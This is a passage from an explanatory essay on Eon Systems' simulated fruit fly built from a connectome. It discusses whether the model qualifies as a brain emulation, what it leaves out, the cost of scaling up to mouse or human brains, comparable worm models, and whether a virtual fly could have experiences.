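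The video is probably so convincing because the fly's walk looks natural, but it would look just as natural if a person were steering with a joystick. Pober and Schwitzgebel's mimicry argument applies to the walk, because designers built the walk to look like a fly's. The argument is harder to apply to the decision to groom or eat, which results from copied wiring.

*Fly Brain Connectome Used To Trade Stocks And Play Games* (Posch, 2026) describes more surprising uses of the same kind of map. If someone connects an output neuron to a stock market account instead of a leg, its activity buys shares. This resembles Bishop and Nasuto's chess program, which could also run a light show. But Eon's connections are less arbitrary, because the neurons that steer its virtual fly also help to steer real flies.

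According to Türkiye Gazetesi, the neuroscientist Dan Turner-Evans pointed out that the achievement relies on the FlyWire data published in 2024. The newspaper also reports experts' view that nobody had uploaded a living fly's personality or passing thoughts. Eon Systems had run a static map of a brain together with a physics engine, a program that calculates how objects move. The criticism is fair, and Eon concedes most of it. The company describes the virtual fly as a combination of components that others had published, and says the simulation doesn't prove that structure alone can reproduce everything a fly does. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, still maintains that the company uploaded a fly's brain.

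### Is it an emulation?

In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for emulating whole brains that listed eleven levels of detail. A model at the first level contains only large functional modules, like a conventional AI program. The fourth level has individual neurons that fire, the fifth adds the channels in their membranes, and the sixth adds the concentrations of chemicals inside them. The eleventh goes down to quantum mechanics. Most of the experts at a workshop they organized expected that an emulation would need the fourth, fifth or sixth level. The fly model is roughly at the fourth.

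*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopts the roadmap's requirement that an emulation reproduce a brain's internal causes "at a chosen level of biophysical detail", not only its outputs. A language model trained on somebody's diary would not qualify. If you asked it about a childhood event the diary didn't mention, it would probably make something up, whereas an emulation would remember the event or say it couldn't.

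Whether the fly model counts as an emulation is partly a matter of definition, because the modeller chooses the level. Zanichelli and colleagues, including Philip Shiu, therefore also compare models on several scales. They call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons, and the fly model narrowly qualifies, with about 91% of the neurons in the finished map. On the scales for learning and for neuromodulators, which are chemicals that change how neurons respond, it is at the end marked "pure simulation".

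The model's main omissions have different causes:

- Neuromodulators include dopamine and many neuropeptides, and help to make a hungry fly respond differently from a full one. The model treats dopamine neurons as ordinary excitatory neurons and ignores neuropeptides. This is a practical omission, because electron microscopes reveal little about molecules. Expansion microscopy, which swells tissue until a light microscope can show its synapses, preserves molecular labels and may fill part of the gap.
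- Gap junctions are also missing for a practical reason, since sharper images would show them.
- Learning is impossible in the model because its connection strengths never change. Programmers could add rules for changing them, but they would need to know which synapses change in a living fly, and when. This is a practical problem too.
- Individual differences are only partly there. The connections come from one fly, but the electrical properties come from other studies, and researchers have no recordings of this fly's brain at work. It is too late to make any, but they could record from the next animal before mapping its brain.
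- Metabolism affects how neurons fire, and programmers could add equations for it. To that extent, leaving it out is a practical decision. But the model still wouldn't maintain its own hardware, any more than the simulated bacterium does. That omission is one of principle, though it matters to the fly's mind only if writers like Seth are right.

Most of these omissions show that this replica isn't very accurate yet. They don't support the sculpture argument, because that argument is meant to apply to even the most accurate replica.

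### How far it is to a mouse or a person

The practical problems grow with the size of the brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest piece of mouse brain mapped in comparable detail is one cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the whole. It contains roughly 120,000 neurons, nearly as many as an entire fly brain, and proofreaders have corrected only a small fraction of them. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. Researchers have fully corrected 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells they identified in it.

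Mapping brains has become much cheaper. The first roundworm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent work on young zebrafish cost about $100 a neuron. At the zebrafish price, mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion and a person's 86 billion would cost $8.6 trillion, though mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. Storing the images of one human brain would take at least 2 zettabytes, or 2 billion terabytes.

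Computing power is a smaller obstacle. Researchers have simulated networks of simplified neurons that approach the size of a human brain. But nobody has mapped a human brain, so the wiring in these simulations isn't any particular person's.

Recording a brain's activity may be harder than mapping it, because researchers can spend years imaging a dead brain but can only record from a living animal. The best recordings in mice cover about a million neurons at once, or roughly 1% of the brain. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons at once in any animal, even the roundworm. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore hope to use small animals to learn how to infer what neurons do from their structure and molecules, and then apply this to larger brains.

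### Does wiring predict behaviour?

Work on the roundworm that Hendricks and Hayworth argued about suggests that this will be difficult. Biologists published the worm's wiring in 1986, after 15 years of work, but for decades nobody could build a model of the worm that did much.

OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has produced a simulated worm that can crawl. Its neurons send signals to its body, but at last report the body sent nothing back. In BAAIWorm, from 2024, signals travel both ways. It models 136 neurons in far more detail than the fly model does, including 14 types of ion channel, and its worm zigzags towards a chemical that attracts it. But its builders adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms, so its success is weaker evidence on whether wiring alone can predict activity.

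In 2023, researchers activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded, measuring how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often didn't follow the wiring diagram, because the worm's neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals called neuropeptides, which travel outside synapses. No model of the worm includes neuropeptides yet.

The fly's brain has hundreds of times as many neurons as the worm's, yet it was easier to predict. One reason is that most of the worm's neurons probably vary their signals smoothly instead of firing in spikes, so a rule based on spikes suits them badly. Another is that the worm researchers measured thousands of pairs of neurons, whatever their function, whereas Shiu and colleagues concentrated on feeding and grooming. If somebody tested the whole fly brain in the same way, the model would probably do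 worse. Shiu and colleagues cite the worm study as a reason to expect poor predictions wherever signals outside synapses are important.

Experiments on flies could also help settle Hayworth's dispute with Hendricks about whether a detailed map would show what an animal had learned. Researchers could train some flies to avoid a smell, leave others untrained, map all their brains and ask modellers who hadn't seen the training to identify the trained flies from the maps. If the modellers succeeded, that would show that a map can contain a particular animal's memory. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the memory might be in molecules that the microscope missed.

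A related test is under way in zebrafish. Researchers have recorded the activity of more than 70,000 neurons in one young fish and are now mapping the same fish's brain. They will then be able to compare the activity predicted from its wiring with the activity they recorded.

### Could the virtual fly feel anything?

After Eon's announcement, Braathen asked on the Effective Altruism Forum about the welfare of simulated flies, reasoning that a complete copy of a fly's brain should in theory feel pleasure and pain. Braathen leaned towards thinking the virtual fly could feel, but became much less confident after learning from the company's technical account that the copy was far from complete.

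The details of the brain model give more reasons for doubt. None of its 127,400 neurons fires unless somebody stimulates the model, and even a strong taste of sugar activates only 455 of them. The model also has no hunger, so it would respond to sugar the same way after a thousand simulated meals as before the first. If a fly enjoys sugar partly because it needs food, the model lacks much of what would make the taste pleasant.

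Researchers could correct all these faults. A later model might have hunger, learn, and have neurons that are active even when nothing is happening around it. It might also pass every behavioural test that a living fly passes. If it reproduced the right organization in enough detail, a functionalist who believes that flies can suffer would have good reason to worry that the model could too. Seth would still doubt that it felt anything, and so would supporters of IIT if it ran on an ordinary computer.

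As with a human upload, no experiment on the virtual fly's behaviour could settle this disagreement. A fly can't even describe its experiences, and people disagree about whether living flies feel pain.
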